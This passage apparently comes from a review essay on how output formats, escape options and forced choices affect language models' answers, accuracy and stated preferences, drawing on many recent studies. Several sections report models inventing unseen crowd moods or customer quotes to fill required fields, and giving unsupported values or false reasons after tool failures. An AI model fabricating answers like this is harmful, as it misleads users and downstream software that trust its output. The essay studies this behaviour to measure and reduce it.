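A model in this test has to break either the instruction, by picking a sentiment from the list, or the schema, by refusing. The result shows which one each model broke. Phi-4 broke the schema, so a required format doesn't always override a conflicting instruction.

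### What PhantomFill does not explain

Usman proposes that companies train models to treat following a schema as a requirement and abstaining as only a preference, so models follow the schema when the two conflict. This fits GPT-5.5's results, but no experiment in *PhantomFill* varied the training. GPT-5.5 may just as well have treated a required field as a request for its best guess, as people do on paper forms.

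One result fits the explanation poorly. Sonnet described the mood of an unseen crowd in 90 percent of trials but never invented an unheard customer's words, although both schemas had required fields. Usman's suggestion, also untested, is that safety training may have taught Sonnet to treat inventing one person's words as a harm and summarizing a crowd as ordinary inference.

Usman also argues that resistance to inventing answers comes from training, not size, because Haiku and Opus mostly refused while Sonnet, which is between them in capability, did not. Results from three models are enough to show that resistance doesn't simply rise with capability, but not to identify its cause.

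*PhantomFill* has a single author, Usman, and uses artificial inputs in English. Usman ran the commercial models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add instructions that users can't see, so the rates for these models may differ when a developer calls them directly.

### Whether models use an escape value

Adding an escape value helps only if the model uses it. Six of the nine open-weight models never used it, and Phi-4 and the smaller Gemma rarely did. The larger Gemma used it in 40 percent of trials, so Usman's summary that all nine ignored the option is too strong for that model.

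Usman also ran five of these models under constrained decoding that allowed the escape value. All five still invented a reaction every time. In about 200 replies, they never used the escape value for sentiment, themes or the quoted reaction, but they used it twelve times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Usman concludes that the models can produce the value but avoid it where using it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that a post's tone makes "positive" a likely continuation but is weaker evidence of how controversial the post was.

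The same kind of model may readily use an escape option in another task. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answers to two in every five questions about long passages. In one format, they put the options for five questions into a single list and asked the model to match each question with an option or with none. In the other, they asked each question separately and included "none of these" among its options. The table gives results for four of their eleven models.

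| Model | Unanswerable questions answered anyway: shared list | Same, with "none of these" printed | Answerable questions declined: shared list | Same, with "none of these" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 38% | 3% | 27% |

Qwen2.5-7B never used the escape values in *PhantomFill*, but here it chose "none of these" for 62 percent of the unanswerable questions. Small open-weight models therefore do not always fail to use an escape value. Printing the option may not explain all of the improvement over the shared list, since matching five questions at once is also a different task.

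With the option printed, ten of the eleven models also declined more of the answerable questions. If answering an unanswerable question and declining an answerable one each count as one mistake, the second format produces fewer mistakes for Gemini 3.6 Flash only when more than about 44 percent of the questions are unanswerable. For Qwen3-32B, the threshold is about 19 percent. A shop might still accept the extra refusals, because an employee can look at a declined case, whereas an invented answer may go unnoticed.

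How the prompt describes the escape value also matters. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions and let nine models reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt included an instruction to abstain if no listed option was valid and a scoring rule of four points for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. The models still picked a wrong option 10 to 52 percent of the time, with GPT-5 at 11.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7 percent.

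Lack of knowledge explains little of this behavior. Kim and Jung looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run with the right option present. After that option was removed, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 10.2 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 19.4 percent. Some of these cases may reflect flawed questions, where the filtering missed a remaining option that was also defensible.

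Changing the penalty from half a point to two points barely affected the results, but the wording of the instruction mattered. On questions it could solve, Gemini 3 Flash picked a wrong option 31 percent of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, 33 percent when it advised abstaining if uncertain, and 9 percent when it mentioned that there might be no valid option. Advice about uncertainty may not have helped because a model that has solved the problem isn't uncertain about the answer, only unable to find it in the list.

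Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a similar benefit from naming the failure. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance, made it look them up with a tool, and had the tool return an unusable result. In 14.1 percent of 688 cases, the model either gave a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for declining. Two instructions to check the tool's result reduced this rate to 4.5 and 6.5 percent respectively. Requiring the model to begin with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" reduced it to 0.9 percent.

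Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to giving the model a named state it can report instead of an answer. But the instruction also listed what counts as a failure, such as an empty result or unreadable text, and that list may explain part of the difference. The position of the status line probably matters too, since the model writes it before the answer. The researchers tested the status line on only one model, and a larger model from the same family judged the replies.

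### Moral dilemmas with more than two options

An escape value lets a model decline to decide, while a wider set of options can let it make a different decision. In the refund case, the options could include a compromise between approving and denying, such as replacing the headphones without refunding the money. They could also include a way to reframe the problem, such as treating the claim as a defect and passing it to the manufacturer.

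In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added one option of each kind to 307 two-option moral dilemmas. About half the dilemmas are human conflicts adapted from film plots, and the rest are situations an AI system might face. Fifteen models and human participants chose from the original two options and from all four. The researchers shuffled the options to limit order effects.

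Given two new options alongside the original pair, people chose a new one in about 61 percent of dilemmas, and models did so in about 60 percent on average. The compromise was usually the more popular of the two new options. Both shares are only modestly above the 50 percent expected from random choice among the four options.

The models' average also combines two very different rates. People wrote the new options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The models chose the human-written options 41 percent of the time, which is below chance, and the GPT-5 options 82 percent of the time. Human participants chose them at nearly equal rates, 60 and 62 percent respectively. Because the two sets cover different dilemmas, Choi and colleagues can't tell whether the models were responding to the style of the options, their quality or the situations.

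The wording of the question also affects the answers. Under the main prompt, models had to judge whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the last criterion favors a compromise. With a neutral prompt, all twelve models in a follow-up test chose the new options less often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 66 to 53 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 66 to 64 percent.

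Adding options also changed which values the models appeared to hold. Choi and colleagues had another model label the values behind each chosen option. In the human dilemmas, when new options were added to the original two, the share of GPT-5's choices that reflected freedom fell by 7.1 percentage points and the share that reflected wisdom rose by 8.4. Among the human participants, the share reflecting freedom fell by only 0.8 points.

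The two-option answers may still be right. A model can consistently prefer approving a refund to denying it, and prefer a replacement to both. But its answer to the two-option question doesn't predict what it would do when a replacement is possible.

### Does a forced choice reveal a hidden preference?

Some researchers remove the middle option. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), models could choose a selfish, balanced or altruistic option. Every model chose the balanced one every time, which made it impossible to compare them. Andric therefore dropped that option and gave 24 models 17 scenarios with two choices each, such as whether a friend with 100 dollars should keep it all or donate it all. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time on average, ranging from 48 to 85 percent.

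Andric treats the balanced answer as a way to avoid committing, and concludes that forced choices "reveal true preferences hidden by hedging". But keeping half the money and donating half is also a decision, and a model that prefers it has to give its second choice when the format allows only the two extremes.

If the forced answers expose a real preference, they should agree with other signs of it. Andric also asked the models to rate their own altruism. The ratings correlated with the forced choices at 0.36, which was not statistically significant. With only 24 models, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so it doesn't settle whether the forced answers expose a real preference.

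Questions with right answers allow a more direct check, because a model that abstains on questions it can answer should do better than chance when it has to choose. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions. Three models chose it for 34.5 percent of the questions on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Without that option, the models got about 66 percent of the same questions right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

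Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered, but that is true of only some of the questions. A model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 66 percent on two-option questions. Forcing a choice recovered some real knowledge, but by this estimate about two thirds of the forced answers were guesses that couldn't be told apart from known answers. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions had little effect.

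The models chose an unrelated third option, such as "Cerulean", almost as often as they chose "Unknown", and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Part of the reason may be that logic tests of this kind often include "Unknown" as a third verdict, meaning that the premises don't settle the question, so a model may interpret any third option that way.

Preferences are harder to check because they have no answer key. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between two states of the world by replying with only "A" or "B", and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) then asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another on a five-point scale. The model chose "No preference"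 for every pair among eleven countries. On a four-point scale without that midpoint, its answers produced a ranking of the countries.

Even in the forced format, an indifferent model could split its answers evenly, because Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and record how often each side wins. Khan and colleagues also compared each pair in both orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the ranking. GPT-4o probably does favor some countries when it has to pick one, but this preference disappeared when it could call the lives equal. The preference is therefore poor evidence of how GPT-4o would act when it can treat people equally, and better evidence of how it would act when it must choose one person.

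In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preferences models express in forced choices predict their other choices. They asked 24 models to compare pairs drawn from 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and ranked the values from the answers. They then ranked the values again from the actions the models chose in 3,000 dilemmas, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

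When the models had to pick a side in both the value comparisons and the dilemmas, agreement between the two varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2. The researchers then allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" in the value comparisons and built the ranking only from the remaining answers. The models gave a neutral answer to between 48 and 100 percent of the comparisons, yet agreement with the forced choices in the dilemmas rose markedly, with Llama's correlation reaching about 0.7.

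Forcing the models to replace their neutral answers made the prediction worse. It should have improved the prediction if those answers had mostly concealed real preferences, so the result suggests that many of the forced answers were closer to noise. The preferences that the models stated voluntarily did carry over to two-option dilemmas. These results agree with Huang's finding that firm moral preferences persist across formats, while close decisions depend on the format.

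When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models. Those models gave so many neutral answers that too few decisive ones were left to rank 16 values reliably. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the models have no preferences. But it limits what can be predicted from Llama's correlation of 0.7, which comes only from dilemmas in which the model had to pick a side.

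## Different choices in prose and in JSON

The output format can change a model's choice even when it allows every answer. Questions with no wrong answer, such as "Name a tree", show this most clearly because accuracy doesn't affect the choice.

Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked 44 models 31 questions. Thirty ask for a member of a category, such as a fruit, a cheese or an occupation, and the last is "Pick a word". The plain version ends with "Reply with one word only." The JSON version replaces that sentence with a request for JSON in the form `{"word": "oak"}`, with a placeholder in place of "oak". Parikh did not enforce the JSON format. Each model answered each question four times in each version.

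The plain replies are therefore single words, not prose. The questions come from *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026). To check whether the one-word limit matters, its October version also asked 105 models without a length limit. Oak made up 94 percent of the one-word answers and 95 percent of the first choices in longer replies. For apple, the figures were 83 and 84 percent. Names were an exception. The most common painter was Picasso in one-word answers and Vincent van Gogh in longer ones, presumably because "Picasso" is a complete answer in one word. For most of these questions, one-word answers are a fair substitute for free text when the models are taken together.

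### How unusual an answer is

Parikh scores each answer by how rare it is among the other models' answers to the same question in the same format. The score is called *answer-choice surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂((n + 1) / (N + V))

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers. Suppose the other 43 models name a tree 172 times, 160 of those answers are "oak", and there are six different trees in all. "Oak" scores 0.14 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 7.5 bits. Each additional bit means the answer is half as common among the other models. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, so a low score means it mostly answers as the others do.

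The average score fell from 1.80 bits in plain replies to 1.58 in JSON, so a typical answer became about 16 percent more common among the other models. This 0.22-bit drop is smaller than the difference associated with reasoning in the October census, which compared 25 models with reasoning on and off and found that the average score was 0.56 bits lower with it on.

The change was largest for "Pick a word". The most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41 to 64 percent of replies, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. The other three had no dominant answer. The most common insect changed from ant to butterfly, the board game from chess to Monopoly, and the dance from salsa to tango.

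JSON may not have caused the insect result. When Parikh repeated the plain questions in September and October, butterfly had overtaken ant in those answers too. Ordinary variation can change which answer leads when two are nearly tied.

After a correction for testing many models, only six of the 44 models changed their scores by more than chance would readily explain, and all six became more conventional. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell the most, from 2.63 to 1.32 bits. The scores of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 0.31 to 0.92 bits. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 barely changed, but they already gave mostly common answers and had little room to become more conventional.

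Extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again, but Parikh estimates that this accounts for only 0.05 bits of DeepSeek's drop. Less random sampling is another possible cause, but it can't explain much of the overall result, because the number of different answers per four runs hardly changed across the 44 models. DeepSeek's answers did become more repetitive, however. In the October census, its score fell by 1.20 bits when Parikh requested the least random setting. Some of its drop in JSON may therefore come from less scattered answers rather than new favorites.

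The score also misses some changes and exaggerates others. A model that swaps one common answer for another keeps roughly the same score. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose by 0.56 bits in JSON, although its own answers changed less than the typical model's. Most of the rise came from other models moving away from the answers it kept giving. The six models with significant results are therefore the ones that became detectably more conventional, not all the ones that chose differently.

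### Answers that appear in only one format

To study choices directly, Parikh identified *stable defaults*, answers that a model gives repeatedly even though most models give a different one. For example, when asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 names gouda, while most models name cheddar. Parikh found 144 such defaults in the plain replies and asked the question behind each one another 20 times in both formats.

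JSON significantly changed the distribution of answers for 76 of the 144 defaults, or 53 percent. The statistical threshold allows about a tenth of such findings to be false positives, so most of these changes are probably real. In 29 percent of cases, the model switched outright to the most common answer. This partly reflects how the defaults were selected, since a model that abandons an unusual answer will often land on a more common one, so the number of changes is better evidence of a format effect than their direction.

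Some defaults appeared only in JSON. When asked for a color, Fable 5 always answered "cerulean" in JSON and never in plain replies. Most models answer "blue", so JSON made Fable less conventional here, contrary to the average trend. When asked for an occupation, Fable answered "carpenter" 90 percent of the time in JSON and never in plain replies. Parikh had first found such answers by looking for words that a model gave in all four JSON runs and never in plain replies, and 81 percent of them held up when he asked 20 more times.

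Two models that agree in one format can also differ in the other, so comparing them only in a chat window can miss the difference. When asked to name a fruit, Fable and GPT-5.6 Terra both named mango in all 20 plain replies. In JSON, Terra named apple every time, while Fable stayed with mango in 19 of 20.

Parikh argues that this matters because people usually evaluate models in chat, but software often receives the models' answers as structured output. A shop that asks for gift ideas in JSON may get a narrower range than its staff saw when they tried the model in chat. Less variety is not a problem for tasks with one correct value, such as copying an order number from an email.

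### JSON, XML and other notations

Parikh also asked for the answers in four other forms. XML puts the answer between two tags, YAML writes it after a label and a colon, and CSV puts it in a row below a column heading. The fourth, which is not a data format, puts square brackets around the answer.

| Requested format | Change in average surprisal, in bits | Statistically significant? | "Serendipity" as a share of picked words |
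|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word | – | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | Yes | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | Yes | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 | No | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 | No | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | Yes | 41% |

The average for each format includes only models that followed it at least 90 percent of the time, because formatting errors can look like originality. Granite, for instance, produced valid CSV about 1 percent of the time, and its malformed replies would have raised its score by 1.49 bits.

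Parikh suggests that JSON and XML have the strongest effect because developers train models to write tool calls and structured answers in them, whereas models mostly only read YAML and CSV. If so, models have learned to put a conventional value in a field that software will read. The wording of the requests probably doesn't explain the difference, since all four data formats use the label "word" and only two had a reliable effect. But Parikh tried only one wording per format and could not vary the models' training.

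The last column of the table also fits the explanation poorly. When models could choose any word, YAML concentrated the answers as much as JSON did, and CSV did so to a lesser extent. Parikh therefore thinks ordinary training text plays a part too, perhaps because values in data files tend to be standard ones. He has no firm explanation for the brackets but suggests they may look like a fill-in-the-blank game.

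Published training checkpoints offer some indirect evidence on whether fine-tuning creates the format effect. In the October census, Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of its training. Before *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from example replies, it never picked "serendipity" in 199 tries. Afterwards, it picked "serendipity" more than any other word, 14 percent of the time. The fine-tuning data include an artificial tool for generating random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. This is a correlation, and the answers were plain words. Asking the same checkpoints the JSON questions would be a more direct test.

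Structure in the prompt can also narrow answers. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five small open-weight models with and without their *chat template*, the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Across nine writing and question-answering tasks, answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones restored only a little of the variety, so the familiar markers cannot be the whole cause. In a model that Yun and colleagues trained, leaving out the template also lowered answer quality, so some of the added variety may not be useful.

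### Why enforcement added almost nothing

The JSON results so far come from requesting the format without enforcing it. Parikh also enforced a schema for the 36 models whose providers supported it. The average score for these models was 1.79 bits in plain replies, 1.56 with the request alone and 1.53 with both the request and enforcement.

This is expected given how masking works. Almost all the models already wrote valid JSON when asked, so the mask had little to remove, and the schema still allowed them to name any tree.

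The result does not apply to an enum that omits the model's preferred answer. It also does not isolate the effect of constrained decoding, because some providers do not apply the constraint inside the decoder.

### A simulated purchase

A format can also affect choices between a few fixed options. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), GPT-4o plays a shopper who can buy Pampers or Huggies diapers, or neither. The prompt describes both brands and prices Huggies at 30 cents per diaper. The price of Pampers varies from 25 to 40 cents, and the model answers 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices. The share of Pampers answers at each price forms a *demand curve*, which market researchers use to estimate how strongly buyers respond to price.

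When GPT-4o could phrase its answer freely, it almost always chose Pampers at prices below 30 cents and chose them about half the time at 34 cents. When it had to answer in one word, the share of answers choosing Pampers stayed closer to 0 or 100 percent and changed more abruptly between them. A company using the one-word answers would conclude that a small price change near the switching point moves more buyers than the free-form answers suggest. Sun and Zhang do not establish which format better matches the behavior of real shoppers.

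They also asked the model to state the probability of each choice as a percentage. The curve was almost flat, with Pampers between 42 and 49 percent at every price, including prices at which the model had nearly always chosen it. Stating a probability is a different task from making a choice, so this comparison changes more than the format, but it shows that GPT-4o's stated probabilities are a poor guide to its actual choices.

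One-word answers probably differ from freely phrased ones because the instruction to use one word, or the lack of any words before the brand, changed the brands' probabilities. The different openings of freely phrased answers, such as "I would choose" or "Based on the information provided", are unlikely to explain much of the difference. Sun and Zhang recorded each brand's probability at the token that determined the reply's choice, and at any given price it varied little between replies.

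Token probabilities can also make it possible to detect format effects with fewer runs. To estimate price sensitivity within 10 percent, Sun and Zhang needed 5 runs per price using the probabilities and 93 using only the choices. The method requires a provider that reveals token probabilities, and it is harder to apply when a model reasons at length before choosing.

### A null result for approvals and denials

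*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It tests whether emotional stories sway models that apply rules. In nine cases, a model acts as a loan underwriter, a grade appeals officer or a triage nurse. For example, a loan requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the model should deny it. One version of the prompt adds a distressing personal story and another adds neutral text of similar length, neither of which affects the rule.

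Chun and Elkins used JSON in their main experiment. In a follow-up with eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, they compared JSON with free text in which the model explained its reasoning and stated a decision. The story lowered the approval rate by 0.8 percentage points in free text and by 0.5 in JSON. They report the difference between the formats as 0.2 points (the figures are rounded).

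That figure measures how far the format changed the models' susceptibility to emotional stories. It does not measure how far the format changed the overall approval rate. The following imaginary results show why the distinction matters:

| Format | Approvals with neutral text | Approvals with emotional story | Effect of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 30% | 29% | −1 point |
| JSON | 45% | 44% | −1 point |

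Here JSON raises approvals by 15 points, but the difference in susceptibility is zero. So a model might still approve more loans in one format than in the other, despite the 0.2-point figure.

The estimate is also somewhat imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for each of the two story effects extends about three and a half points on either side. If the two estimates are independent, their difference is uncertain by about five points in either direction. Extracting decisions from the free text added some noise, because for about a fifth of replies the software took the first decision word it found. Chun and Elkins can rule out a large average effect of format on susceptibility, but not a small one.

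### What might separate these cases

These experiments used different models, formats and outcomes, and none varied the type of task while holding the rest fixed. Any explanation of why format mattered in some experiments but not others is therefore an inference.

One possible explanation is the number of available answers, since "Name a tree" has hundreds and a loan decision has two. But GPT-4o's choices in the diaper simulation still depended on the format, even though it had only three options and never chose "neither", so a short list of options is evidently not enough to prevent the effect.

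Weak preferences are a more promising explanation. They fit the moral dilemmas, where close decisions were the most sensitive to wording and order. The most common answer across models also changed only in categories where no answer dominated. But Parikh's stable defaults complicate this explanation, because they show that even a consistent answer can depend on the format. Terra named mango in 20 of 20 plain replies, which looks like a strong preference, but named apple in 20 of 20 JSON replies.

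Nothing in Terra's prompt favored mango or any other fruit, whereas the loan applicant's score of 672 is below the required 680 in any format. An explicit rule may stabilize a decision because the model can derive the same answer from the same facts each time. In the diaper simulation, the price gave the model a reason to favor one brand, but no rule set how much more Pampers was worth.

Three borderline cases from Chun and Elkins offer weak support for this, although they tested emotional stories in JSON rather than a change of format. When an applicant's credit score was exactly 680, the models approved the loan every time, with or without the story. When a grade appeal depended on whether a 40%-finished assignment showed "substantial progress", the story raised approvals by 8.2 points, but the confidence interval ran from −1.5 to 17.9.

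A shop could use refund cases to test whether explicit rules make decisions less sensitive to format. It would write one set of cases that the thirty-day limit settles and another in which the model must judge whether a fault justifies an exception. It would then give both sets to the same models in free text and in JSON, with the same opportunity to reason, and count the approvals in each format. If explicit rules do reduce the effect of format, switching formats should change more approvals in the second set.

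## Whether the model can reason before it answers

Two formats can allow the same answers but give the model different amounts of space to work out which answer is right. The text a model writes can influence its answer only if it comes before the answer.

In the refund case, a model that must reply with one letter can't write out its reasoning before it decides, and neither can one whose schema lists `decision` before `reason`. If `reason` comes first, the model can go through the thirty-day limit and the fault on delivery before deciding. A model with hidden thinking can reason before it writes any part of the required format, so even a one-letter reply may follow a long chain of reasoning.

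In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 hard competition mathematics problems. The model solved 56 percent when it could reason in free text, 17 percent when the prompt asked for a JSON object containing only the answer, and 59 percent when the object also had a field for reasoning. Three other models lost little or nothing with the answer-only object. Fan requested the format but didn't enforce it, so those models may have written out their reasoning before the object.

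Forcing a model to call a tool can prevent it from reasoning before it answers. On a set of 100 problems, GPT-4o mini solved 60 percent in free text but only 10 percent when it had to submit its answer through a tool, because it wrote only the call's arguments. When tool use was optional, it called the tool on only 8 problems and solved 57 percent overall.

A prompt can also lead the model to answer first without mentioning fields. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt telling it to set out the situation and the goal before recommending an action, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same method inside a product's much longer prompt, which included instructions such as "Lead with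 specifics". The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. In one reply it wrote "Short answer: Walk." and then worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. The longer prompt differed in many other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of order.

The order of the answer and explanation makes little difference in some tasks. In *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (2025), Qwen2.5 was slightly more accurate at comparing images of networks when it answered before explaining.

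### How the dispute over accuracy began

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that structured formats make models worse at reasoning. They compared free text with a JSON mode, a format request in the prompt, and a two-step method in which the model answers in prose and then converts its reply to the required format. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku.

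One task was to join the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on it in JSON mode than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. In JSON mode, every reply gave the answer before the reason, so the loss reflects the lack of reasoning before the answer more than JSON's syntax.

A different problem, JSON that the software could not parse, probably explains much of another large loss. On grade-school mathematics, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87 percent when asked for JSON of any kind and 23 percent when the prompt specified a schema. Tam and colleagues also report that the software could not parse 60 percent of its JSON replies on this test. Parsing failures do not explain why Llama 3 8B fell 38 points on the last-letter task, where the software failed to parse only 0.15 percent of its JSON replies.

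However, JSON mode helped Gemini 1.5 Flash with a classification task, choosing among 49 medical diagnoses, perhaps because the format kept it to the listed answers. Similarly, *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) found that constrained decoding often made instruction-tuned models worse at generation tasks but left their classification performance stable.

The main objection was that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for different formats. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Will Kurt ran new experiments on the same datasets and concluded that structured generation improves results. Resolving the disagreement required experiments that changed one factor at a time.

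### Separating the request from the enforcement

Lee and colleagues provided such a design in April 2026. They define the *format tax* as accuracy in free text minus accuracy in the required format. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. Their printed examples of the mathematics formats put a reasoning section before the answer, so the model could write out its working first.

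The design compares free-text answers, answers to a prompt that requests a format, and answers to the same prompt with constrained decoding enforcing the format. The difference between the first two conditions measures how much requesting the format hurts performance, and the difference between the last two measures the additional harm from enforcing it.

For the six open-weight models with thinking off, requesting the format lowered scores on the reasoning tests by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, test and format. In 36 of those 39, the effect was already present with the request alone.

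Enforcing the format raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 56 to 92 percent but did not improve accuracy. Malformed replies are therefore unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy, especially since the scoring software also searched them for answers.

The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
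| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

*Change in accuracy from free text, in percentage points, averaged over three reasoning tests and several versions of the prompt, with thinking off.*

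The three newer closed models, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, performed no worse on average when the prompt requested a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok did better on the logic puzzles, apparently because the required structure made them work through the clues more reliably. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether these models avoid the drop in performance because of special training, other training or greater capability.

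GPT-5.4 nano lost 15.9 points under enforcement, and the loss came from formats other than JSON. With enforced XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, as it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output focused on JSON.

A small drop in accuracy can hide many changed answers. When the prompt requested a format, the open-weight models got 24 percent of the questions they had answered correctly in free text wrong. Since free-text accuracy was about 61 percent, roughly 15 questions in every 100 went from right to wrong. Accuracy fell by only about four points, so around 11 in every 100 must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs.

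The loss may come from changes in how much the models write. In 71 percent of comparisons, the structured reply was shorter than the free-form one. Right answers turned wrong least often when the two replies were about the same length, and more than 40 percent of the time when the lengths differed most. This correlation doesn't show that the change in length caused the errors, because a hard question could cause both an unusual length and an unstable answer.

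### Reasoning first and formatting second

If working out an answer and formatting it interfere with each other, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues separated them in two ways. In the first, the model answers in free text without knowing about the format, and a second call converts the answer. In the second, the model thinks in a hidden scratchpad before writing the structured reply.

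| Method | Average gain | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, then conversion | 6.8 points | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Hidden thinking, then structured reply | 9.2 points | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 |

Qwen3-8B's score on the logic puzzles, for example, was 11 points below its free-text score with a single call and one point above it with two calls.

Some of these gains are larger than the loss they were meant to repair. On the science questions, Olmo 3.1 32B with one call scored 2 points below free text, and with two calls it scored 8 points above. Removing interference from the format should only restore free-text accuracy, so the second call probably does something else as well, such as finishing an answer that the first call left incomplete.

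Hidden thinking did not help with writing, but converting a finished draft did. Qwen3-32B's writing quality fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX and by only 0.5 when it converted a draft to LaTeX. Lee and colleagues found nearly the same result when the text was judged without its markup, so the judge was not simply penalizing LaTeX commands. However, conversion needs two calls and about twice as many tokens.

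### When enforcement costs more than the request

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite pattern for one model, with enforcement lowering accuracy more than the request did. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 83.9 percent in free text, 80.5 percent when the prompt asked for JSON, and 55.2 percent when the decoder enforced it. The same enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.2 points, and the request raised it by 4.2. Thinking was off in all these runs. In an earlier run with thinking on, Qwen3-8B's free-text accuracy was just 27 percent because the replies reached the length limit before giving an answer.

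Nguyen and colleagues argue that such losses usually come from unequal prompts or formats. In their experiments on open-weight models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. On the last-letter task, for example, a second model extracted the answer from Qwen3-8B's free reasoning, and enforcing the form of that answer raised accuracy from 69.4 to 72.4 percent.

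Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot make the right answer less probable, but their proof assumes that the reasoning text stays the same. A mask that applies from the first token can change the reasoning as well as the answer, so the proof does not rule out the result for Llama. They also state that the effect of constraining the reasoning is generally indeterminate.

Llama's loss may also be specific to mathematics or to the schema. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the same model on taking food orders. The model handled 31.7 percent of orders correctly when the prompt requested JSON and 36.0 percent when the decoder enforced a schema. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is −0.7 to +9.3 points, which is incompatible with a loss near 25 points on that task.

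### Long schemas and limited capacity

Another explanation for the format tax, from Fan, is that following a format and solving a problem draw on the same limited capacity. A capable model has enough for both, but a weaker one working near its limit does not.

To test this, Fan used a long JSON schema that required the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. Requiring this much content could reduce accuracy even without JSON, so Fan also used a prompt that required the same content in prose. The table gives the percentage of hard mathematics problems each model solved.

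| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
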